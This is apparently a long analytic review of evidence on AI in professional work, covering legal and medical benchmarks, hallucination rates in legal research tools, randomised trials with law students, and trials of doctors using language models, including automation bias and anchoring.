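| November, stricter scoring | Artificial Analysis | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% |

Models have almost certainly improved at this work, but the improvement has been measured less precisely than the table suggests. The testers used different judges and different software around the models. Before the November runs, Harvey also removed 17 criteria that no model could have met and replaced a document that did not match its task. Claude Fable 5 led in July with 14.2%, but its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored only 5.0% in Vals AI's November run and 7.2% in Artificial Analysis's. Either the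 newer model is worse at legal work or the changes in method affected the scores a good deal.

The private test set also has only 120 tasks. At a score of 25%, the sampling error is about four percentage points, so the top five models on the Vals AI ranking, which scored from 23.3% to 27.1%, are effectively tied.

The cost per task has fallen while the scores have risen. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $51 and took 22 minutes per task in May. Gemini 4 Argon cost $10.55 and took 29 minutes in November.

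### From single criteria to whole tasks

A model can meet 96% of the criteria but complete only 27% of the tasks, because a task is complete only if the model meets every criterion. If a model meets each of *n* criteria independently with probability *p*, it meets all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. With an 83% chance of meeting each of eight criteria, it would complete about 23% of tasks (0.83⁸).

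Harvey's tasks average about sixty criteria, which makes the effect much larger. With sixty independent criteria, a model that met 99% of them would complete only 55% of tasks. Raising that 99% to 99.8% would increase the share of tasks completed to about 90%.

Treating the criteria as independent is only an approximation. If they were independent, Gemini 4 Argon, which meets 96.3% of criteria, would complete about 10% of sixty-criterion tasks, but it completes 27%. On the same assumption, Opus 5's partial-credit score on Legal Research Bench implies that it would meet every criterion on roughly 40% of tasks, but it does so on 55%.

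Errors cluster for a few reasons. An agent that overlooks one contract in the software deal fails the criteria on that contract's facts, severity, cost and remedy. Some tasks are also easier than others on all their criteria. Marking schemes vary in length too, from one to 31 items on Legal Research Bench, so a model has a much better chance of a perfect score on the short ones than the average length suggests.

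The more useful score depends on what a lawyer does with the output. The all-pass score is a fair guide to how often a firm could send the work out unread. The single-criterion score is closer to the share of a draft that a reviewer would keep, and a draft that is 96% right could still save a lot of time if its errors are easy to spot. Omissions usually aren't easy to spot, because the reviewer has to know the documents well enough to notice what the memo leaves out.

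The published all-pass scores also lack a human comparison, so readers cannot tell how often a good associate with the same folder and instruction would meet all 57 criteria, and it might not be often.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) comes closest to such a comparison. It gave 200 American legal research questions to a group of lawyers and to four AI products: Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited authority for 40%, and presentation for 10%. The AI products averaged seven points more than the lawyers, according to Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

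This was a partial-credit score, so it doesn't show how often either side got everything right. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) also reports that the market leaders, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not opt in, and that vLex withdrew before Vals AI published the results.

### False statements in legal research tools

The best-known figures on hallucination in professional legal software come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), which tested vendors' claims with more than 200 legal queries. LexisNexis was then advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said that its tools avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers preregistered the study, publicly committing to the questions before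 running them, and marked every answer by hand.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 working without a legal database. But Lexis+ AI, the best of them, answered only 65% of queries accurately, and Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

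The definition covers more than invented cases, and many errors were misreadings of real decisions. Westlaw's tool described a federal policy on swearing in broadcasts as arbitrary and capricious, when the Supreme Court had held the opposite. It also gave an answer in which the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which a state court cannot do on a question of federal law. A lawyer who checked only that the cited case existed would have missed the first error.

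Newer tests measure something different, so they cannot show how much the 2024 rates have fallen. Drozdov and colleagues found that 4.3% of runs met every criterion but failed because a cited link was invalid or did not lead to the claimed authority. That figure excludes bad citations in answers that were already wrong. Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the documents in the task folder and counts false statements serious enough to mislead a reader on a point of substance. In November 2026, Astra for Law 6.2 made about three such statements per hundred tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 made 75.

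Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest share among the fifteen leading entries, but made 168 serious false statements per hundred tasks. Its all-pass score was 8.9% after Artificial Analysis accounted for the false statements. Marking schemes mostly list what an answer must contain, so a model can satisfy them and still make false statements.

These figures are for general models and a newer legal product, so they provide little evidence about the tools Magesh and colleagues tested. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a Thomson Reuters evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed the company's CoCounsel Legal product on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is the Thomson Reuters vice-president responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, and the company also wrote the benchmark.

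### Medical reasoning

Multiple-choice medical exams are mostly no longer informative tests of AI. OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning* quotes Peter Brodeur, a doctor at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, as saying that models now consistently score close to 100% on these exams. Researchers have turned to written cases, in which the model must list possible diagnoses itself.

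*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 30 April 2026) is one of the largest comparisons of AI with doctors. It tested OpenAI's o1 series, an early family of reasoning models, in six experiments. One used 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The o1-preview model included the correct diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. Its accuracy was 73.5% on cases published after its training data ended and 79.8% on earlier ones. The difference is not statistically significant, which suggests that the model was not simply remembering published answers.

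Another experiment tested o1-preview on five cases about what to do next for a patient. Its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources and 41% for doctors who also had GPT-4.

The emergency department experiment matters most for practice because it used real records, which the researchers did not clean up, from 76 randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The o1 model and two attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors) each listed likely diagnoses at three points in the visit, using only the information in the record at that time. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without being told who had written them, and nearly always said they could not tell.

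| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage, on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| When the emergency doctor saw the patient | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1's lead over the two doctors was widest at triage, where the record contains the least information. The sample was small, and the counts at triage were 51 patients for o1 and 42 and 38 for the doctors. At admission, o1 led the better doctor by two patients. The marking was also imprecise, since the two markers gave the same score only 54% of the time.

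The comparison probably understates how well doctors do in practice, because they worked from text alone and could not examine patients or see their distress. Two doctors at one hospital are also a weak basis for claims about doctors in general. On a set of teaching cases, the model was no better than doctors or GPT-4 at listing the dangerous "cannot-miss" diagnoses at triage. On six older diagnostic cases, it scored 97% against 74% for doctors with conventional resources, but with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

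Brodeur and colleagues describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept. They point out that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and that a better list of diagnoses does not necessarily improve those decisions. However, the study tested o1, which is two years old and much weaker than current models, so it probably understates what AI can now do with a written record.

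Other tests cover medical work that case reports leave out. HealthBench, from OpenAI, has 5,000 health conversations on subjects from emergency referrals to global health, and physicians wrote its marking criteria. This brings doctors' judgement into the scoring without having them read every answer, but like marking schemes in law, the criteria can miss mistakes that nobody thought to list. Artificial Analysis also runs a test from the company Wisedocs that uses long, fragmented medical records of the kind insurers review, where much of the work is piecing together the patient's history.

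### Tests across many occupations

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine industries. OpenAI developed the 220 tasks in its public set with professionals in those fields. The model has to produce work such as documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, judges compare two models' work without knowing which model produced which, and their preferences determine each model's Elo rating, a type of score also used to rank chess players.

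An Elo rating ranks models by how often judges prefer their work. It does not measure how much of that work a professional could use, because judges can prefer a deliverable that is still unfit to sign. A single rating across 44 occupations is also weak evidence of how well a model does in the licensed ones, since a high rating might come mostly from sales or administrative tasks.

### Work outside the tests

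Test designers need questions with settled answers so that they can mark responses consistently. Drozdov and colleagues therefore left out strategy, judgement under uncertainty, client counselling, negotiation and drafting choices with no single correct answer. Legal analysis and strategy was the largest category of billed time in the law-firm invoices that Remus and Levy studied, so the excluded work is a good part of what clients pay for.

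Clients also rarely give a lawyer all the relevant facts unprompted. In the trailer question, the special lease rules apply partly because the haulier received the finance company's purchase contract before signing the lease. The question includes this fact, but a real client would probably not think to mention it, and a lawyer would have to know to ask. Legal Research Bench does not test whether a model asks for missing facts, and Drozdov and colleagues list asking for clarification and deferring to a human as subjects for future work. Harvey's tasks are harder because they hide important facts among irrelevant documents, but the folder still contains every fact the agent needs.

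Professional work usually continues after the first answer. A doctor sees whether the treatment is working and changes the diagnosis if it isn't, and a lawyer may have to revise the advice when the other side replies. The emergency experiment gave o1 more information at each stage, but the hospital's doctors had chosen the questions and tests. According to OnPage, the researchers also warn that a model might name the right diagnosis while recommending unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. A diagnostic accuracy score would not record that harm.

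Benchmarks also leave out the time a lawyer spends checking the AI's work before signing off on it. The lawyer responsible for the deal memo has to decide how much of the folder to reread, and that reading may be most of the remaining cost when the AI writes the memo in half an hour for about ten dollars.

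## Randomised experiments on legal work

Randomised experiments, unlike benchmarks, measure the person and the tool together. Researchers assign people by chance to work with or without AI, so a difference between the groups should come from the tool rather than from, say, faster lawyers having adopted it first. Most of the evidence on legal work comes from four trials published between 2024 and 2026. All the participants were law students, and Daniel Schwarcz, a professor at the University of Minnesota Law School, co-wrote three of the four papers.

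### GPT-4 in 2023

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports a trial from the summer of 2023 that used GPT-4, then the strongest general-purpose model available. The results are now mostly of historical interest, but the design is a good introduction to the later trials.

Sixty Minnesota students enrolled for a flat fee of $300. Over the summer 22 people dropped out, volunteers from a waiting list replaced them, and 59 finished. Each student watched about two hours of training videos and then did four tasks remotely, two with GPT-4 and two without:

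- a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), with a limit of five hours
- a two-page contract between a homeowner and a house painter, two hours
- a one-page section of an employee handbook on breaks for pumping breast milk, one hour, with the student finding the law
- a memo advising a client whether to put an allergen warning on a product, based on four supplied cases, five hours

Students were told to imagine a fee-sensitive client and to stop once they would feel comfortable handing the work to a supervising attorney. They recorded their own time. A single investigator graded all the work on a given task without knowing who had used AI.

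| Task | Average time without and with GPT-4 | Time saved | Average grade without and with GPT-4 (out of 4) | Difference in grade (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 161 and 122 minutes | 24% | 3.14 and 3.31 | +0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) |
| Contract | 70 and 48 minutes | 32% | 3.00 and 3.24 | +0.24 (0.07 to 0.41) |
| Handbook | 37 and 29 minutes | 21% | 3.20 and 3.26 | +0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) |
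| Client memo | 244 and 216 minutes | 12% | 2.92 and 2.85 | −0.07 (−0.34 to 0.18) |

The time savings were statistically significant on every task, but the estimates were imprecise. For the complaint, the data are compatible with a saving of anywhere from 13 to 64 minutes. Quality improved significantly only on the contract, by about two-thirds of the gap between a B and a B+. The percentage of time saved was smallest on the longest task, so the overall saving was smaller than most of the individual percentages. On average, the four tasks took a total of about 8.5 hours without GPT-4 and 6.9 with it, a saving of 19%.

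Choi and colleagues also concluded that GPT-4 narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students, because weaker students gained most on the two tasks where it improved quality. When students wrote the complaint without GPT-4, each extra point they had scored on a different unaided task predicted 0.66 more points on the complaint. When they wrote it with GPT-4, each extra point predicted only 0.16 more.

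The evidence for levelling is weaker than these figures suggest, because the two groups had different unaided tasks. The 0.66 comes from students whose other unaided task was the contract, also a drafting exercise. The 0.16 comes from students whose unaided tasks were the handbook and the memo, and grades on those two were barely correlated even without AI. Some of the apparent levelling may therefore come from the choice of tasks. But Choi and colleagues cite experiments with management consultants and other professional writers that also found the largest gains among the least skilled, so the general pattern is fairly credible for models of that period.

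### A research tool and a reasoning model

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools in October 2024: the reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, a legal research product from vLex that uses retrieval-augmented generation. Each of the 127 students, from Minnesota and the University of Michigan, did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI, and the tools rotated so that every task had students in all three conditions. Two law firms and the two law schools funded the trial. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access but did not fund it.

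*The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the trial's entry in the public AEA RCT Registry, sets out the measures. Law professors scored each piece of work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and the average of the five was its quality score. Students reported how many minutes they spent, and productivity was the quality score divided by those minutes. The researchers planned for 153 students. They registered the trial more than six weeks after it ended, so the entry is not proof that they chose these measures before seeing the data.

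Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists the tasks on which each tool improved quality.

| Task | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal memo for a partner | Better | Better |
| Analysis of a complaint | Better | Better |
| Motion to consolidate cases | Better | Better |
| Persuasive letter on a non-compete clause | Better | No clear gain |
| Email to a client | No clear gain | Better |
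| Non-disclosure agreement | No clear gain | No clear gain |

According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), o1-preview raised quality by 10% to 28% and Vincent by 8% to 15% on the tasks where they helped. Students also finished five of the six tasks faster, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent. The clearest quality gain in the 2023 trial was in drafting a contract, but this trial found no quality gain on its contract task. Each trial included only one contract, so together they are weak evidence about transactional work in general.

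In the published article, Schwarcz and colleagues report that AI raised productivity, measured as quality per minute, by between 50% and 130% on five of the six tasks. On this measure, a letter that scores 3 and takes half an hour equals one that scores 6 and takes an hour, though a client would not treat them as interchangeable. The figures are also higher than the separate results for quality and time would suggest. If o1-preview's largest quality gain and largest time saving had come on the same task, its quality per minute would have risen by 78% (1.28 ÷ 0.72), but the earlier working paper of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported gains of up to 140% for that tool. This is probably because averaging each student's own ratio gives a lot of weight to the few who finished very quickly.

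Most of the gains were in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and accuracy improved much less. o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three tasks, but it made work more accurate only on the complaint analysis, where students worked from a single supplied document. Vincent made work less accurate on one task. A supervising lawyer may read a clear, well-organised memo less suspiciously than a clumsy one with the same mistakes.

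The graders found eleven hallucinations (misstated or invented material) in work done with o1-preview, three in work done with Vincent (a tool that retrieves real sources) and four in work students did without AI. These numbers are small. If o1-preview were no more prone to hallucination than unaided students, a split at least as uneven as eleven to four would still happen by chance about one time in eight.

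Students thought o1-preview was better for speed and Vincent for quality, but the grades and times showed roughly the reverse. In the 2023 trial, by contrast, students correctly guessed which tasks GPT-4 helped with most. A law firm that chooses between products by asking its lawyers which they prefer could easily pick the wrong one.

### Taking the AI away

Neither of these trials tested whether students understood the law they had written about. Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, expected that students who let AI read for them would struggle once they had to reason alone, and they registered that prediction in advance. About 100 second- and third-year Minnesota students took part in the autumn of 2025. The subject was obscure: servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that bind later owners of an object. Midwest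 Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the four stages:

1. **Synthesis, 75 minutes.** Students wrote a memo setting out the legal rule from five sources. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half worked unaided.
2. **Comprehension, 10 minutes.** Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions without the sources or AI.
3. **Application, 60 minutes.** Everyone wrote a memo applying the rule to a new client's situation. Nobody had AI, but students could consult their own first memo.
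4. **Revision, 20 minutes.** Everyone used Gemini to improve the second memo.

The AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better than the control group's, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The AI group did no worse on the closed-book questions, and it wrote better application memos than the control group even though neither group had AI at that point.

Schwarcz explained the result in the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* The AI group's later advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo. Schwarcz infers that AI gave students a better grasp of the rule, which they retained.

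Another explanation is that the AI group may have had better notes without having learned more. Students had their first memo beside them during the application task, and the AI group's memos were much better. Controlling for memo quality would remove the advantage under either explanation. The closed-book questions are a better test of understanding, and on those the reported result was that AI did no harm, though six questions are too few to detect a modest difference. It is therefore safer to conclude that AI did not damage understanding over an afternoon than that it improved it.

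The way students used the AI probably mattered too. They had instructions to upload the sources, ask the AI for a synthesis, read the sources to check it and follow up on anything unclear. Schwarcz accepts that a differently structured experiment might have produced the result the researchers predicted.

A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) argued that the 75-minute limit was too short for unaided students to absorb the material, so the trial had compared AI with hurried reading. Schwarcz replied that the packet was under 5,000 words, the memo only about 750, and that the control group used 69.46 minutes on average, which in his view shows they had enough time. An average that close to the limit could equally mean that many students worked until they had to stop. Schwarcz also said that the researchers could not tell how students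 had divided their time between reading and writing. But he is right that lawyers often work under deadlines and that a comparison under time pressure is relevant to them.

In the last stage, students with weak application memos improved them with Gemini, and students with strong ones made them worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted small wording changes that blurred a precise point, though he calls this speculation. Regression to the mean could explain part of the pattern. Some memos score highly partly through luck or a generous grader, and their scores will tend to fall on a second marking even if the text is no worse. Low scores will likewise tend to rise. Everyone used AI at this stage, so there was no group revising by hand to show how much of the change would have happened without AI.

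Schwarcz also said that o1-preview and Vincent had helped strong students as well as weak ones in the 2024 trial. If so, the losses at the revision stage may be due more to last-minute polishing than to AI in general. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, the researchers advise using AI on narrow parts of a project, only where the lawyer can assess the output, and sparingly when tired or short of time. The trial did not compare narrow with broad use, or rested with tired students, so this is informed advice rather than an experimental result.

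Outside law, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a longer follow-up. Undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay with or without AI, then all took tests without it. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher straight afterwards and kept the advantage a week later. Their later unaided essays also improved in style and relevance, especially among those who had used AI to explain concepts.

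A week is very short compared with the years it takes to train a lawyer. The more serious worry is that people who rely on AI from the start will never learn to trace an argument or notice an ambiguity. These trials cannot test that because their participants had already completed at least a year of law school. Schwarcz says there are no data on long-term skills and bans AI for first-year students. Testing the effect on new students properly would mean following them for several years, by which time the tools would have changed.

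### What ten minutes of training does

Students in the Minnesota trials were told to use AI and shown how. Lawyers at work can usually ignore a tool, and many do. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, made AI use optional. They randomly divided 164 law students into three groups for an issue-spotting examination, in which students identify the legal problems raised by a set of facts. One group had no AI, one could use a language model, and one could use it after about ten minutes of training.

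Only 26% of the untrained group used the model, compared with 41% of the trained group. The trained group scored 0.27 grade points higher, about a third of a letter grade (p = 0.027, so a gap at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if training had no effect). Students given access without training did no better than those with no AI, and they wrote shorter answers.

Chen and Bao then tried to separate two ways training could have helped, by persuading more students to use the model or by teaching existing users to use it better. Their method, principal stratification, sorts people by what they would have done under each condition. The estimates favour the first explanation, but the confidence intervals are wide.

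The first explanation is hard to accept on its own. Training raised use by 15 percentage points. If only those extra users benefited, they would have had to gain an average of 1.8 grade points each (0.27 ÷ 0.15), nearly two whole letter grades, to lift the group's average by 0.27. Even if all 41% who used the model benefited, the average gain would be about 0.66 points each, well over twice the largest gain in the 2023 trial. Perhaps the training also helped students who never opened the model, or access without training slightly hurt the others. Chance may also have inflated the estimate, as often happens when a modest-sized trial finds a statistically significant effect. I expect a repeat of the experiment to find a smaller effect.

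The effect on use seems easier to believe, and it matches what training providers report. Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here’s What We Learned* (2026) reports Factor's survey of 200 people in law firms and companies' legal departments. More than 80% of legal teams had broad access to AI tools, but fewer than a third said they were very confident using them for legal work. Factor sells training, so its survey is weak evidence about how much training helps.

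### From students to practising lawyers

Schwarcz would like to repeat the experiments with practising attorneys but says he has not been able to afford it. He thinks he would need at least 100 of them for about three hours each, which would cost $90,000 at $300 an hour. The 2023 trial paid each student $300 for up to fifteen hours. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports that J.J. Prescott, a Michigan co-author of the 2024 trial, hopes law firms and companies will run their own evaluations. A firm is well placed to do so because it already records its lawyers' hours and could give a new tool to a random half of its teams first.

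It is hard to predict whether experienced lawyers would gain more or less than students. Schwarcz expects them to gain more because they are better at judging a draft and asking for what is missing. But GPT-4 helped weaker performers most, which suggests that experienced lawyers would gain less because they already do the work well. The answer may depend on the task. A senior litigator might gain little on a familiar kind of motion but a great deal on a question from an unfamiliar field, provided they know enough to catch the mistakes.

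Most of the trial tasks, like the legal benchmarks, supplied the relevant facts. Many also supplied the law, and the 2026 Minnesota trial split one assignment into separate stages. Schwarcz calls that structure quite artificial and thinks it may be one reason AI helped. Another commenter on Leiter Reports distinguishes work where the legal framework is settled, such as applying a test to new facts, from work where the lawyer has to construct one, such as counselling a client through an emotionally difficult dispute. The trials almost exclusively covered the first kind.

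The students had no real client, and nobody would sue or discipline them over an invented case. Lawyers who face those consequences would probably check more, which would reduce both the errors and the time saved. But the students gave the assignment their full attention, and a lawyer with several other matters open may check less.

The trials also used models that are now out of date. Tests of AI working alone show large improvements since GPT-4 and o1-preview, so a trial with current tools would probably find larger gains in quality. Choi and colleagues described their estimates as a lower bound because models would improve and lawyers would have specialised products and more practice. But better tools could also make people more careless. The same paper cites research on recruiters suggesting that people have less reason to stay attentive as AI improves, and the size of that effect with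 a strong model cannot be measured in a trial with a weak one.

### Time on a task and cost of a matter

The trials timed single tasks, but clients pay for a whole matter. Suppose a small lawsuit takes 100 hours. A junior lawyer bills 70 hours at $300 an hour, including 30 hours of drafting, and a partner bills the remaining 30 hours at $700, for a total of $42,000. If AI cuts drafting time by 24%, as GPT-4 did with the complaint, the junior lawyer bills 7.2 fewer hours and the bill falls by $2,160, or about 5%.

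That assumes the partner's work stays the same. The trials timed only the students, so they cannot show whether a supervisor would need longer to review a draft written with AI. In this example, three extra hours of a partner's time would cost $2,100 and cancel almost the whole saving.

| Drafting time saved | Extra partner hours | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0 | −$2,160 (−5%) |
| 24% | 3 | −$60 (about zero) |
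| 50% | 0 | −$4,500 (−11%) |
| 50% | 3 | −$2,400 (−6%) |
| 100% | 3 | −$6,900 (−16%) |

A clearer, better-organised draft can also save the client money on partner time. If it spares the partner three hours of rewriting, that is worth nearly as much as the 24% saving in drafting time. The quality gains in the later trials may therefore affect the cost of legal work more than the gains in speed, although none of those trials measured partner time.

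Whether the client saves money depends on how the firm charges. Under hourly billing, the client saves if the firm records fewer hours and doesn't raise its rates. Under a fixed fee, the firm keeps the benefit, but only if it has other paying work to fill those seven hours, because the junior lawyer's salary stays the same.

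## Randomised experiments with doctors on written cases

The trials of AI in medical reasoning recruited practising doctors, while the legal trials recruited students. Many of the medical trials also tested the model alone on the same cases, so they can compare it with doctors using their normal resources and with doctors who also had the model. Doctors usually scored higher with AI than without it, but no higher than the model alone.

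The basic design varies little. Each doctor receives several written cases, usually based on real patients, and has about an hour to write down possible diagnoses or a plan of care. Researchers randomly choose which doctors may use the model. Experienced doctors then grade the answers against a marking scheme without knowing who or what wrote them.

### Two trials with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 50 American doctors recruited in late 2023. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. The six cases had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed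 up to three next steps.

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Goh and colleagues estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without AI, but that estimate comes from three runs through six cases, and the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

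Goh also led *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a trial of management reasoning, meaning decisions about tests and treatment. These decisions depend on more than the diagnosis. When a scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung, a doctor might order a biopsy at once if the patient is unlikely to come back, or repeat the scan if the patient has a short life expectancy.

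In this trial, 92 doctors worked through five cases, receiving the information in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted gain of 6.5 percentage points. The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it. The marking scheme did not deduct points for wrong answers, but a separate review rated similar shares of both groups' answers as potentially causing severe harm (7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without).

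Both trials used a model that newer ones have since surpassed. In a later *Science* comparison by Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview scored about twice as high as that model on the same five management cases.

### Who answers first

Goh and colleagues suspected that doctors had prompted GPT-4 badly. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore built a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions already included, so that doctors only had to paste in the case. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* reports their test of it with 70 doctors in the winter of 2024–25, using Goh's six cases and marking scheme.

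One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. The other group answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise them. In both groups, the system could then produce a summary that compared the two sets of diagnoses and criticised each one.

Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who answered before seeing it averaged 82% after revising their answers. Doctors averaged 75% without AI, and the AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. That was a secondary outcome with a wide confidence interval (1.1 to 16), so it is only weak evidence that seeing the AI's answer first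 helps.

Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the collaborative design, because plain GPT-4 had helped doctors so little on the same cases. This is plausible, but both groups had the summary, so the trial did not compare the design with any alternative. The doctors were also more used to AI than those in Goh's first trial, with about 39% using it at least weekly compared with 16%. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who later revised them, and some of these doctors might have improved on a second look without AI.

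The trial also found that the AI's second opinion was often not independent. The system was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. In a sample of 58 cases, however, its "independent" list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

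In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published cases to 21 configurations of eight models, sometimes with notes from a fictional clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. With those notes, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include the correct diagnosis in their lists of possible diagnoses. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that raters thought could kill the patient, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

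Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered much of the lost accuracy. Software could address the problem more directly by hiding the doctor's answer from the model until the model has finished its own, and hiding the model's answer from the doctor until the doctor has committed to one. Everett's answer-first group was meant to work roughly this way, but pasting everything in at once prevented it.

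### When the advice is wrong

Over-reliance, which researchers often call automation bias, means accepting AI advice that one should have rejected. The clearest test with a language model is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

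Doctors offered sound AI advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Doctors could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, doctors lost about 28 points on each of those cases. Current models probably give seriously wrong advice on far fewer than half of cases. If the advice were wrong in one case in twenty and doctors deferred to it as much, their average score would fall by about 1.4 points. But doctors may check less when a tool is nearly always right.

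*Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment on mammograms that suggests how that could happen. Radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which they believed came from a new AI product, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

Warnings can improve doctors' scores when some of the AI's advice is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence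 interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because these doctors saw both warnings together, the trial cannot separate their effects.

Citations are a less dependable safeguard. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The doctors then saw an AI assistant's answer with passages from its sources, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own. In 48 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. Doctors who thought a citation supported the wrong answer kept their own in 8 of 23 of these decisions, while those who saw no support kept theirs in 23 of 25.

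The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so the difference may partly reflect how hard the questions were. Still, it shows how retrieval-augmented generation can mislead a careful reader. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct.

Advice that leans in one direction can also change care, even when no single recommendation is clearly wrong. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital, where they offered a chatbot to patients rather than to doctors. The chatbot attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of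 liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a drug its chatbot recommended than over an unnecessary test.

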